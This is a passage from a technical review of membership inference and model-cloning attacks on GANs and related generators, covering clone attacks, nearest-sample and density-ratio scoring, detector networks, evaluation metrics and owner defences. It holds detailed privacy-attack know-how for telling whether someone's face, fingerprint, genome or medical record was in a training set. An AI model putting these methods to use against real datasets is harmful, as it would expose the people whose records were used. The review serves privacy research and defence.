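The clone attack's advantage over guessing shrinks as training-set members make up more of the pool, and it was negligible when 90% of the pool were members. This is partly because guessing scores higher, which leaves less room for improvement. When 10% of the pool are members, guessing scores 10% and a perfect attack would gain 90 points. The clone attack on faces gained 30, a third of what was possible. When 90% are members, guessing scores 90%, and a third of the possible gain is about 3 points.

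Hayes and colleagues suggest that a few members are hard to detect whatever the size of the training set, and that missing them hurts the attack more as the set grows. They reject the alternative explanation, that targets with more training data leak less, because their direct attack stayed near 100% at every size. But the direct attack uses the target's discriminator, while a clone depends on traces of the training data in the target's samples. Those traces can fade much sooner as the set grows, as they did when Chen and colleagues attacked GANs using samples alone.

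Among the records labelled as members using the clone's scores, the highest-scoring fifth had the highest precision in every setting. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set, or who prefers a few reliable predictions to many doubtful ones, could therefore label only the highest-scoring records as members.

The attack worked best after 50,000 training steps, which took about 42 minutes on one graphics card. At 32 samples per step, that is 1.6 million samples, 32 times as many as in most of Hu and Pang's experiments. Hayes and colleagues put the cost at $2,352, using the same Google prices as Hu and Pang. They seem to have deducted 1,000 free training steps instead of 1,000 free images. Deducting the images gives $2,398.50. With known members and non-members, 15,000 steps were enough, at a stated cost of $672.

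Buying 1.6 million samples would cost between $10,240 and $144,000 at the prices Mi and colleagues list for services that return altered images. An attacker could instead collect 50,000 samples and train on them repeatedly, but the clone's discriminator might then memorise them, which would make its scores less useful for judging real records.

### A second test, on fingerprints

Cavasin, Mari and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Membership and Identity Inference Against Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran the same attack on GANs that generate fingerprints. They trained four targets on 1,200 to 9,600 scans, with three scans of each finger. Half the records in each pool were members, and the non-members came from people whose fingerprints the target had not trained on.

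An attacker can't measure the attack's success during training, so they needed another sign of when to stop. They stopped when the clone's Inception Score was close to the target's:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

Here p(y|x) is the set of probabilities a pretrained classifier gives its labels for image x, p(y) is their average over all images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p(y|x) is from p(y). The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image but gives different images different labels. It can't exceed the number of labels. Cavasin and colleagues report scores of about 1,600 from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Such classifiers normally have 1,000 labels, so they probably used some variant of the formula.

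| Training scans | Members in the top 20 | Members in the top 200 | Members in the top half | The same, with other scans of the members' fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 13 | 132 | 66% | 68% |
| 2,400 | 12 | 108 | 54% | 54% |
| 4,800 | 19 | 144 | 57% | 57% |
| 9,600 | 14 | 126 | 59% | 58% |
| Guessing | 10 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

The most striking result is the 19 members in one target's top 20, which guessing would almost never produce. But guessing would put 12 or more members in the top 20 about a quarter of the time, so the results for two of the other targets mean little on their own. The top halves are better evidence, since all four contain more members than guessing would give, by margins that luck is unlikely to explain, although scans from the same person are not independent.

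For the last column, Cavasin and colleagues replaced the members with scans that the target had not trained on, taken from the same fingers. The attack did about as well, so it detects something about the people in the training set and not the particular scans. This is arguably worse for privacy, because an attacker is more likely to have some scan of a person's finger than the exact one in the training data. The attack could also be detecting something less personal, such as how hard certain volunteers pressed on the sensor.

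### The samples set the limit

Everything in a clone comes from the target's samples and from the attacker's own choices, such as the architecture and the random starting parameters. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from:

I(T; C) ≤ I(T; S)

T is the target's training set, S is the collection of samples, C is the clone, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a record did not affect the samples, no attack on the clone can detect that it was in the training set. More generally, the best test on the clone is no better than the best test on the samples. This limit does not apply to information the attacker got elsewhere, such as a list of known members.

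Suppose the target produces a near-copy of one patient's scan once in every 100,000 samples. A collection of 50,000 samples then has a 61% chance of containing no near-copy, in which case a clone trained on it could not learn about that patient from near-copies. In 1.6 million samples, the near-copy would appear about 16 times. Collecting more samples therefore increases what a clone can learn about the patient, and a better clone cannot make up for having too few.

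A clone can still be useful, because nobody has the best possible membership test. Unlike a fixed set of samples, a clone lets the attacker choose latent codes, follow gradients towards a given record, and generate any number of images offline, without paying for them or alerting the owner. Hayes and colleagues found that ranking records by their average distance from the target's samples did no better than guessing, which suggests that this extra access matters.

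Training a clone can also destroy information, because a generator has limited capacity and tends to smooth over the rare details where a memorised record would appear. A clone helps if it makes more information usable than it loses, and the inequality doesn't show whether it does.

### What does the clone's discriminator measure?

The clone's discriminator compares the target's samples with the clone's, so its ideal score is:

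D*(x) = p_g(x) / (p_g(x) + p̃_g(x))

The score is high where the target produces an image more often than the clone does. It therefore measures the clone's failures, and it reveals membership only if the clone fails more at members than at other records. The densities below are invented to show how this can go:

| Record | Target's density | Clone's density | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised member | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.71 |
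| Ordinary non-member | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| Unusual non-member | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the target has memorised a record and produces images like it unusually often. The clone has learned the general distribution of images but not this peak, so the record gets a high score. If the clone had learned the peak too, both densities would be 0.010 and the score would be 0.5. A perfect clone would give every record a score of 0.5, so the scores would not reveal which records were in the training set.

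The last row shows a likely source of false positives. Clones tend to make too few images of the kinds that are already rare in the target's output, so unusual records score high whether or not they are members. Someone with an uncommon face or disease would therefore be more likely to be wrongly labelled a member.

The formula also doesn't predict the discriminator's score for images that neither generator produces. The candidates are real photographs, but this discriminator has trained only on generated images. If a photograph is unlike anything either generator makes, both densities are close to zero, and the photograph's score depends on how the discriminator extrapolates.

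In their test on ten people, Hayes and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between the attack's success and the quality of the clone's images. This at first seems to contradict the points above, because if a perfect clone gives no signal, a better clone might be expected to give less.

Both can be true if the signal first rises and then falls. Early in training, the clone's images are blurry, and the discriminator can reject them for that alone. Members and non-members are equally sharp, so it scores them alike. As the clone improves, the discriminator has to rely on finer differences between the target's images and the clone's, including the target's memorised peaks. The signal disappears only when the clone reproduces those peaks too, which the DCGAN clones of 2017 were probably far from doing.

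Image quality and attack success both rose with training time, so the discriminator may have improved because it trained for longer, regardless of how the generator changed. The ten-person test also cannot distinguish a discriminator that became better at recognising those ten people from one that became better at recognising members. To separate these explanations, one could save clones at different distances from the target, train a new discriminator for the same number of steps against each, and compare the discriminators' attack success.

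### Reconstruction through the cloned generator

The attacker can also run the reconstruction attack of Chen and colleagues on the clone by searching for the latent code with which the clone's generator, instead of the target's, best reproduces the record.

A closer copy should help a white-box attack. If the clone's distribution matched the target's exactly, the two generators could produce the same images, though from different latent codes. The difference in codes would hardly matter, because the attack searches all of them. A perfect clone would be roughly as useful to the attacker as the target's own generator, even if the owner had never published it.

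The two attacks therefore need different clones, because reconstruction works only if the clone's generator reproduces the target's memorised peaks, and scoring with the discriminator works only if it misses them. An attacker who saves the checkpoint with the lowest distance to the target, as Hu and Pang do, favours reconstruction, perhaps at the expense of scoring with the discriminator.

Chen and colleagues' results for direct attacks on the target indicate how much reconstruction through a clone could add. For medical records, without calibration, access to the generator raised the AUC by at most 0.13 over samples alone, and by little or nothing for the smallest and largest training sets. Cloning for this purpose looks worthwhile only for training sets of intermediate size, and a clone would provide only part of that gain.

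A low FID between the clone and the target doesn't guarantee that the clone preserves information about any particular training record, because losing a single record barely changes FID. The clone may also have memorised some of the target's samples. A record that resembles one of those samples would then have a small reconstruction error for reasons that have little to do with the target's training set.

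Reconstruction through a cloned GAN could plausibly work, but no published study appears to have tested it. Hu and Pang left further attacks with a stolen GAN to future work.

The nearest experiment is on diffusion models, whose owners often train a smaller, faster model (the student) to reproduce the output of the original (the teacher). In *Membership Inference Attack Should Move On to Distributional Statistics*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested four membership attacks, including Chen and colleagues' reconstruction attack, on a teacher called EDM and two students that had never trained on the teacher's training data. They report that the attacks had high success rates on the teacher but did no better than random guessing on the students.

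This counts against using a clone in place of the original. The students turn random noise into an image in a single step, as a GAN's generator does, and an owner who makes a student has full access to the teacher, which a thief does not. But this isn't a test of a cloned GAN, because the teacher was a different kind of model and the other three attacks measure things specific to diffusion models or to their gradients.

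Li and colleagues found a trace of the training data in the students' output, but only for groups of records. They repeatedly drew random subsets of members, non-members and student samples, and measured the distances between them with the maximum mean discrepancy. The student samples were consistently closer to the members than to the non-members. A photographer who suspects that a company used a whole archive could use this method, given some comparable photographs that the company certainly didn't use, but someone with a single scan could not.

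Work on other kinds of model also suggests that a copy can leak information about the original's training data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues designed attacks on distilled models and found that distillation alone gives the teacher's training data only limited privacy. Li and colleagues recount one of their experiments, in which a classifier trained on many red birds mistook red cars for birds. Its student made the same mistake without training on any of the birds.

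In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) detected records through a student language model even where its loss on a fixed reference answer gave little sign of them. They had the student generate new text and compared the probabilities of the words in that text with those from models trained without the records. But these records were supplied to the teacher during distillation and were not the teacher's own training set.

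These students had more information to learn from than a GAN clone does. A classifier's student can learn from the teacher's confidence in every label, and the language-model students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A GAN's samples come with no probabilities, so the limit they set is probably lower for a clone.

### Surrogate, shadow and reference models

In the attacks so far, the clone is a surrogate, meaning that the attacker attacks it in place of the target. Attackers also train models for two other purposes, and the literature often confuses the names:

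| Model | What it trains on | What the attacker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The target's outputs | Scores records on it instead of on the target |
| Shadow model | Data that the attacker chose, so its members are known | Learns which scores indicate membership, then applies this to the target's scores |
| Reference model | Similar data without the record | Corrects for records that are easy or hard for any model |

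Cavasin and colleagues call their clone a "shadow GAN", but they use it as a surrogate, in place of the target. An attacker uses a shadow model to learn how to interpret the target's scores, but still has to get those scores from the target. A GAN that only outputs samples doesn't provide scores for records.

An attacker can get round this by looking at whole collections of samples. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2020), the attacker trains some generative models with the record and others without it. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups using summary features of their synthetic datasets, and applies it to the dataset released by the target model's owner. This attack requires suitable data for training the shadow models, but no clone.

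Hayes and colleagues tried adding a shadow model to their clone attack, without success. They trained a DCGAN on 10% of the target's training faces, about 132 photographs, and mixed its samples with the target's while training the clone. Top-n precision was about 18%, compared with 40% for the ordinary clone attack, and did not improve with training. So few photographs are hardly enough to train a useful GAN. The attack also did not use the extra model as a shadow model is normally used, to provide examples of how members and non-members score.

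*Membership Inference Attacks against GANs by Leveraging Over-representation Regions* (Hu and Pang, 2021) uses a clone in a white-box attack. The attacker has both of the target's networks but none of its training data. The attacker can score records directly with the target's discriminator, without a surrogate, but still needs a way to tell which scores indicate membership. A clone can provide this because the attacker knows exactly which of the target's samples were used to train it.

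The attacker draws two sets of samples from the target and trains a clone on the first. The first set then serves as members and the second as non-members. The attacker scores both with the clone's discriminator, divides the range of scores into 100 intervals, and computes for each interval:

confidence = r_member / (r_member + r_non-member)

Here r_member is the share of members whose scores fall in the interval, and r_non-member is the same share for non-members. If an interval contains 3% of the members and 1% of the non-members, its confidence is 0.75. Finally, the attacker scores the real candidates with the target's own discriminator and labels only those in the highest-confidence intervals as members.

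Hu and Pang tested this on a StyleGAN and a PGGAN trained on 60,000 faces, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members as candidates. Against StyleGAN, 96% of the records the attack flagged were members, averaged over five runs. But it flagged only about three of the 10,000 members per run, and its AUC was 0.50. Against PGGAN, 59% of the records it flagged were members, and it found about 39 members.

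They reasonably argue that even a few confident identifications violate privacy. But the 96% is based on so few records that one or two mistakes could change it noticeably. The average, spread and maximum they report would fit four runs without a mistake and one in which four of five flagged records were members. If the runs flagged mostly the same faces, the evidence comes from only a handful of photographs.

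For comparison, they also ranked the candidates with each target's discriminator, as Hayes and colleagues do. This was 55.65% accurate for StyleGAN and 51.83% for PGGAN, where guessing would be 50% accurate. These targets had trained on far more images than Hayes and colleagues' DCGANs, and their discriminators revealed little about membership, so a surrogate's would reveal even less.

A copy works more naturally as a shadow model when the target is a classifier, because a classifier returns a score for any record. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the training images with a public image generator and discard those whose label from the target doesn't match the prompt. They train a copy on part of the rest and use its confidence values to learn how to tell members from non-members. They then apply this to the target's confidence values.

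The results were weak, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.56 across five datasets. A comparison attack that knew the target's architecture and had its data reached 0.51 to 0.67. In *GLiRA* (2024), the attacker also distills the target into shadow classifiers to attack models of unknown architecture.

One attack in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) uses distilled copies of a classifier as reference models, in place of models trained on the same data without the record in question. The attack therefore assumes that a copy keeps the target's general behaviour but loses the effect of training on that record. A clone can substitute for the target only if it keeps that effect, so to the extent that the assumption also holds for GANs, a clone would be a poor substitute, though a good reference model.

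## How well do attacks do that need samples but no copy?

Because the target's samples limit what a clone can reveal, an attacker could skip the clone and compare each record with the samples directly. However, the more successful attacks of this kind need real records similar to the target's training data, which the basic clone attack does not require.

### Looking for samples close to the record

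The simplest attack comes from Chen and colleagues. The attacker collects k samples g₁ to g_k from the target and finds the one nearest to the record x:

distance(x) = min over i of L(x, gᵢ)

The attacker calls a record a member if its distance to the nearest sample is below a threshold. Using the nearest sample matters because memorisation affects only the samples close to the record. The average distance to all samples did not help Hayes and colleagues, and it probably measures little more than how typical a record is.

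The attack works very well on small training sets but weakens on large ones. Its AUC was above 0.95 against PGGANs and WGAN-GPs trained on up to 512 faces.

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, count the samples within a radius ε of the record instead:

f(x) = (number of samples with d(x, gᵢ) ≤ ε) / n

If 12 of 10,000 samples fall within the radius, the score is 0.0012. A second version gives more weight to the closest of those samples. Both scores depend on the radius, because a very small one contains no samples for most records and a very large one contains many for every record. They also depend on how the attacker measures distance. When Chen and colleagues reran the attack on faces, they followed its inventors' advice and first reduced each image to 120 numbers by principal component analysis,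 which keeps the directions in which images vary most.

Hilprecht and colleagues tested GANs and VAEs trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. When they judged single records and half the candidates were members, the counting attack was right at most 60% of the time on VAEs and was less effective on GANs. They did better when judging whole sets of records. In this version, a regulator has two sets of equal size, one of members and one of non-members, but doesn't know which is which. The regulator scores every record, takes the higher-scoring half, and picks the set that supplied more of that half. This was right 65% to 75% of the time against GANs.

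A signal that is nearly useless for judging one record can still help identify a set of training records. Suppose a regulator has two sets of 100 records, one of which was used for training, and members make up on average 52% of the higher-scoring half. The regulator would pick the right set about 71% of the time. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest that regulators could prove the misuse of a dataset this way, but the proof could fail if the two sets come from different sources, because one may then lie closer to the samples for reasons unrelated to training.

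### Telling a memorised record from a common one

A record may have many samples nearby because the target memorised it, or because records like it are common. The samples alone can't settle which. For this reason van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, assume that the attacker also has real records from the same population. Their attack, DOMIAS, scores a record by a ratio of densities:

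ratio(x) = p_g(x) / p_pop(x)

As before, p_g is the distribution of the target's samples, and p_pop is the distribution of the population from which the owner drew the training set. The attacker estimates p_g from the samples and p_pop from the real records.

A common record might have a density of 0.100 in the population and 0.105 in the samples, and a rare one might have densities of 0.001 and 0.004. An attacker who looks only at the samples would rank the common record far higher. The ratios of sample density to population density are 1.05 and 4, so DOMIAS correctly picks out the rare record as the one the target produces too often.

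The ratio also doesn't depend on how the data are recorded. If incomes are recorded as logarithms instead of dollars, the densities change, and a ranking by density can change too. But at each point the conversion divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

Van Breugel and colleagues conclude that attacks that look only for dense regions can't find members in sparse ones, so people with unusual records look safe when they are not. In their experiments, DOMIAS's advantage over earlier attacks was largest for uncommon records. However, their main comparison uses California housing data and a VAE for tabular data, so it provides little evidence of how well the attack works on GANs.

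Chen and colleagues use a rough version of the same idea when they calibrate their attack by subtracting a reference model's error from the target's. Van Breugel and colleagues show that this calibration amounts to a density ratio with very crude density estimates. According to *TAMIS* (2025), an attacker can use any density estimator with DOMIAS, and a later attack, MAMA-MIA, replaces the densities with statistics that the generator probably preserved. MAMA-MIA requires the attacker to know the generation method and all its settings.

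### Does the clone do any better?

The clone attack fits the same pattern. The ideal score from a clone's discriminator is p_g/(p_g + p̃_g), which increases with the density ratio p_g/p̃_g. In this ratio, the clone's distribution replaces the population's, so an attacker who has real records from the population doesn't need this substitute.

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks directly. For faces, they cloned every target with a DCGAN, as Hayes and colleagues had done, and calibrated their own attack with a PGGAN trained on a different set of faces. The targets had trained on 20,000 CelebA images. These are the AUCs:

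| Attack | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Nearest sample, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Counting within a radius | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The clone was slightly ahead against the two better generators, but none of the attacks worked well. More samples helped only a little. Against PGGAN, increasing the number of samples from 64 to 100,000 raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.57 for the clone, from 0.51 to 0.55 for the nearest sample and from 0.50 to 0.53 for counting.

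For medical records and location traces, Chen and colleagues report that the nearest-sample attack outperformed the clone. That is true of the calibrated attack in most settings, but the picture changes if you add its results without calibration. The targets here are WGAN-GPs:

| Training records | Medical: clone | Medical: nearest | Medical: nearest, calibrated | Location: clone | Location: nearest | Location: nearest, calibrated |
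|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2,048 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

On the medical records, the clone and the calibrated attack perform almost equally well. The clone beats the uncalibrated attack at every size in the table, and by a large margin with 2,048 records (0.83 against 0.68). On location traces, the calibrated attack clearly beats the clone from 1,024 records upwards, while the uncalibrated attack does so only at 1,024.

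Chen and colleagues describe their attack as simple and training-free. This fits the uncalibrated version, but calibration requires training a GAN on similar real data, which is at least as much work as training a clone. So a clone is probably a useful substitute for real data when the attacker has none and probably adds little otherwise.

The clone attack can also fail. Against a MedGAN trained on only 64 records, it had an AUC of 0.45, worse than guessing, while the nearest-sample attack reached 0.78 without calibration and 0.91 with it. The clone was a WGAN-GP, and the difference in design may have hurt the attack, but the comparison doesn't include a MedGAN clone to test this.

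### Training a detector on samples and real records

Estimating densities is hard when each record has thousands of features. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, avoid it by training a classifier, which they call a detector. It learns to output 1 for the target's samples and 0 for fresh real records, and the attacker then uses its output on a candidate as the membership score. With equal numbers of both and perfect training, the score is:

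f*(x) = p_g(x) / (p_g(x) + p_pop(x))

This puts records in the same order as the DOMIAS ratio, without the need to estimate either density.

Olagoke and colleagues prove that no attack can beat this ranking under a simple model of the generator. In the model, the GAN produces a fresh record from the population with probability β and otherwise copies a random training record:

p_g = β p_pop + (1 − β) p_train

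Now take any rule for flagging records as members. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. If you apply the rule to the GAN's own samples, the share it flags is:

β × FPR + (1 − β) × TPR

At a fixed FPR, the rule that flags the most generated samples also flags the most members. For example, if β is 0.9 and a rule flags 1% of fresh records and 1.4% of generated ones, its TPR is (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is a cut-off on p_g/p_pop, which is equivalent to a cut-off on the detector's score.

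The paper's own measurements show that the model describes these GANs poorly. On genetic data, the detectors distinguished generated records from real ones with 93% to 99.9% accuracy. Under the model, such accuracy is possible only if at least 86% of a GAN's output is copied training records. But Olagoke and colleagues searched about a million samples from their genetic GANs and found no exact copy. The detectors must mostly have learned to recognise flaws in generated data, and the same shortcut is probably why the plain classifier of Hayes and colleagues failed.

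Olagoke and colleagues say that the theorem is better viewed as explaining why the detector beats guessing, and that the detector is probably far from the best possible attack.

They also tried two ways to improve the detector. One adds the candidate's DOMIAS ratio and its distances to generated and real records as inputs. The other, for images, trains a VAE on the real reference images and trains the detector to separate the target's samples from the VAE's. The detector then compares two sets of generated images, as a clone's discriminator does, which removes the shortcut.

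### Why average scores mislead

AUC measures performance across every threshold, including those at which the attack would wrongly flag half of all non-members. An attack that recognises 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.505. This looks harmless, but those members have lost their privacy completely. Another attack could have an AUC of 0.60 without being sure about anyone.

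Researchers therefore now report an attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it finds, at a low false positive rate (FPR). *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the TPR at an FPR of 1% a standard criterion. Random guessing would give a TPR of 1% at that FPR.

Chen and colleagues published only AUCs, so their comparison doesn't show whether the clone or the nearest sample identifies more people with confidence. For the clone, Hayes and colleagues reported a top-n precision of 40% on faces when a tenth of the candidates were members, which roughly converts to finding 40% of members at an FPR of about 7%. This is a strong result, but the target had a small training set. Olagoke and colleagues give the corresponding FPR for CIFAR-10 as 20%. If a tenth of those candidates were also members, the FPR should again be about 7%, so Olagoke and colleagues seem to understate the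 clone attack.

Their own tests on genetic data do report low false positive rates. Each record lists a person's variants at 805, 5,000 or 10,000 positions in the genome where people commonly differ. An ordinary GAN trained on 3,000 people from the 1000 Genomes Project, and a WGAN-GP on 6,500 people from a US database called dbGaP. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over 11 runs:

| Target | Positions | Nearest sample | Nearest sample, minus distance to nearest real record | Detector | Detector with extra inputs |
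|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 805 | 1.02% | 7.79% | 1.89% | 5.31% |
| GAN | 5,000 | 0.88% | 1.36% | 1.52% | 2.00% |
| GAN | 10,000 | 1.10% | 1.07% | 1.38% | 1.72% |
| WGAN-GP | 805 | 0.91% | 1.52% | 2.59% | 2.40% |
| WGAN-GP | 5,000 | 0.93% | 1.62% | 2.95% | 6.40% |
| WGAN-GP | 10,000 | 1.42% | 2.07% | 3.26% | 6.07% |

Without real reference records, the nearest-sample attack did little better than guessing, as van Breugel and colleagues would expect. With them, it had the best result in the table, but this advantage disappeared at 5,000 positions. The detector with extra inputs held up better.

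A TPR of 6.40% means that the attack misses most members, but its positive results can still be useful evidence of membership. If half the candidates are members, about 86% of the people it flags are members, but this falls to about 42% if only one in ten candidates is a member.

Olagoke and colleagues also say that the detector with extra inputs reached up to ten times the rate of guessing, but only at an FPR of 0.1%. They tested on about 500 non-members, and 0.1% of 500 is less than one, so those figures are too fragile to rely on.

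GANs trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images leaked less. AUCs were barely above 0.5, and the best TPR at an FPR of 1% was 2.2%, for a detector attacking BigGAN. Even that attack was picked from several after the results were known. Only 1,000 images were left to serve as non-members, so an FPR of 1% is ten images. DOMIAS did well against DCGAN, but at low FPRs it did worse than guessing against two of the other three GANs.

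One of the distance attacks has almost identical results for all four GANs, including a TPR of 0.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its results therefore probably depend on the candidates and the reference images rather than on the GAN. These results are also among the few that support the claim that attacks on images did up to six times better than guessing.

Olagoke and colleagues leave it open whether GANs really are more private than other generators or whether nobody has yet found the right attack.

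### When non-members come from somewhere else

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report a much higher score in *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*. Their attack is also a classifier that separates the target's samples from real images, but the real images come from another dataset of a similar kind. To attack a model trained on CelebA, for example, the attacker uses faces from the UTKFace dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because the owner of a large model usually trains on everything in a dataset and leaves no unused images for the attacker.

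The AUC was above 0.90 against VQGAN, an image generator trained partly as a GAN on ImageNet, and 0.997 against a diffusion model trained on CelebA. But the non-members in these tests also came from a different dataset than the members. A classifier that had learned to tell CelebA from UTKFace, for instance by cropping or lighting, would score almost perfectly without detecting membership.

Zhang and colleagues tested which of the two explanations holds, but only on diffusion models. When they drew both members and non-members from CelebA, the AUC fell from 0.997 to about 0.54, so nearly all of the original success seems to come from the difference between datasets. They present the 0.54 as a strength because a rival attack designed for diffusion models scored only about 0.52 on the same task.

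There is no such test for VQGAN or the other GANs in the paper, so their high scores can't count as evidence that they leak information about individual records. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the non-members from a set of bedroom photographs, and the attack on VQGAN reached an AUC of 0.956. Telling bedrooms from the varied pictures in ImageNet doesn't require knowledge of the training set either.

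Reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) doesn't solve this problem. When the non-members came from the other dataset, the attack on the diffusion model trained on CelebA had a TPR of 99.8% at an FPR of 0.2%.

The same weakness affects a recent study of synthetic network traffic, which companies can share for testing and security research instead of real logs. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a GAN called NetShare and three generators of other kinds. Its membership attack on the other three reached a TPR of up to 88% at an FPR of 1%. But all the non-members came from two types of traffic that the generators had never trained on. The attacker's classifier also learned from "members" that were not in the generators' training set but were of the same traffic types. It could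 learn from them to tell types of traffic apart, but not to recognize the effect of training on a particular recording.

Tran and colleagues looked for leaked details in NetShare's output rather than running a membership attack on it, because its data format and design differ from those of the other generators. Their measures included the share of network addresses in the training data that reappear in the synthetic traffic, and the share of synthetic addresses that come from the training data. They found that NetShare leaked a substantial number of addresses, though fewer than the two language-model-style generators. An attacker who knows a device's address could search the released data for it without a copy of the model or any scoring. The busiest addresses, which often belong to servers or major clients, were the most likely to reappear.

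NetShare revealed very little about which devices communicate with each other. Its output also differed most from the training data in properties such as packet size, which Tran and colleagues count as better privacy. But a generator is meant to reproduce the overall mix of packet sizes, and doing so perfectly would not necessarily expose any one user.

Most new work on privacy attacks against image generators concerns diffusion models, which earlier studies cited by Mei and colleagues found more vulnerable than GANs. Mei and colleagues used a membership score to steer a diffusion model towards its training images and recovered hundreds of them.

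## What can the owner of a GAN do against copying and membership inference?

The owner of a GAN may want to stop outsiders from making a good copy of it, or to hide whose records it was trained on. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, because an attacker can closely copy a GAN that reveals nothing about the individuals in its training data, and even a poor copy may reveal something about one of them.

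### Handing out fewer samples

Copying and membership inference both need samples, so the simplest defence is to limit how many each user can get. Hu and Pang see almost no other way to prevent a clone from closely matching its target, because an attacker can always train a GAN on whatever samples are available.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested query limits as a defense against membership inference in *Attribute-Based Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses on GANs* (2023). Their attack compares faces one attribute at a time, such as the nose, hair or smile, because a GAN may reproduce someone's nose without the whole face. They ran it on two StyleGANs with between 50 and 100,000 samples, repeating each attack 30 times.

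The closest-match version of the attack worked best with a few thousand samples from one StyleGAN and about ten thousand from the other. With more samples it got slightly worse, because a large enough collection contains a close match even for a non-member. Sun and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of samples offers little protection unless the limit is in the hundreds, which would make the GAN far less useful. But the attack is already fairly weak. In their main tests, the closest-match version reached an AUC of 0.644 on one model and 0.541 on the other.

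A sample limit that stops one attack may therefore not stop another. A limit of 50,000 samples would rule out the clone attack of Hayes and colleagues as they ran it, with 1.6 million samples. It would still allow Hu and Pang's best clone, as well as a direct comparison, which needs far fewer samples. Users can also pool samples from several accounts, and no limit helps once the owner has published a large synthetic dataset.

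### Handing out altered samples

Hu and Pang also tested six ways of altering what users receive, so that a clone learns a distorted version of the training data. Two of these methods change the latent codes, and four change the finished images.

In linear interpolation, the owner picks two of the user's latent codes at random and generates images from nine points on the line between them, repeating this until there are enough images. Hu and Pang argue that this should make a clone worse because the images resemble one another and because the interpolated codes don't follow the distribution the generator was trained on. The mismatch in distribution probably matters little here, because their PGGAN target rescales every code to the same length and the direction of an interpolated code is as random as that of a fresh one. Any harm to the clone therefore probably comes from the resemblance,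 since 50,000 interpolated images come from only about 5,600 pairs of codes and have much less variety than 50,000 independent images.

Semantic interpolation pushes codes towards features that the owner has chosen. Hu and Pang used 12, including eyeglasses, hats, baldness and moustaches. For each feature, they scored generated faces with a classifier and trained a linear support vector machine to separate the codes of the highest-scoring faces from those of the lowest-scoring ones. This gives a boundary in the space of codes, and moving a code z at right angles to the boundary strengthens the feature:

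z′ = z + 3v

Here v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, and 3 is the chosen step size. Each code a user submits yields 12 images, one for each feature.

Of the other four defences, one adds Gaussian noise to each image, another adds noise designed to make an image classifier label every face a goldfish, a third blurs the image slightly, and the fourth compresses it as a JPEG. The Gaussian noise has a variance of 0.001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it typically changes a pixel by about 3% of the range.

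Hu and Pang tested the defences on the PGGAN face generator, with attackers who collected between 10,000 and 90,000 samples. All six defences increased the clone's distance to the training data. Gaussian noise and semantic interpolation kept their effect as the number of samples rose, while the other four gradually lost theirs. Linear interpolation would be expected to lose its effect if it mainly reduces variety, because more samples restore that variety. Semantic interpolation changes the mix of faces, for instance by adding hats and bald heads, and more samples don't correct that. However, an attacker who noticed the surplus of such faces could discard some of them.

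With every defence, the clones still got much closer to the target as the attacker collected more samples. The defences protect the training distribution more than the model.

Hu and Pang call Gaussian noise the best-performing defence. They acknowledge that an attacker may be able to remove it, but they did not test such an attacker. Noise-removal software is widely available, and an attacker could apply it to the samples before training the clone or to the clone's own images afterwards. FID also rises when images are noisy, so some of the measured damage may be faint noise that the clone has learned to reproduce, while the faces themselves are as good as they would be without the defence.

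### Do the altered images still look good?

Hu and Pang conclude that their defences don't harm image quality. They looked at examples and calculated two automatic scores, NIQE and PIQE, which rate images without comparing them with an original. Lower is better for both, and each figure is an average over 50,000 images:

| Defence | NIQE | PIQE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.87 | 42.66 |
| Linear interpolation | 18.87 | 42.62 |
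| Semantic interpolation | 18.87 | 40.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 18.87 | 23.64 |
| Adversarial noise | 18.87 | 37.91 |
| Gaussian filter | 18.87 | 47.80 |
| JPEG compression | 18.87 | 35.99 |

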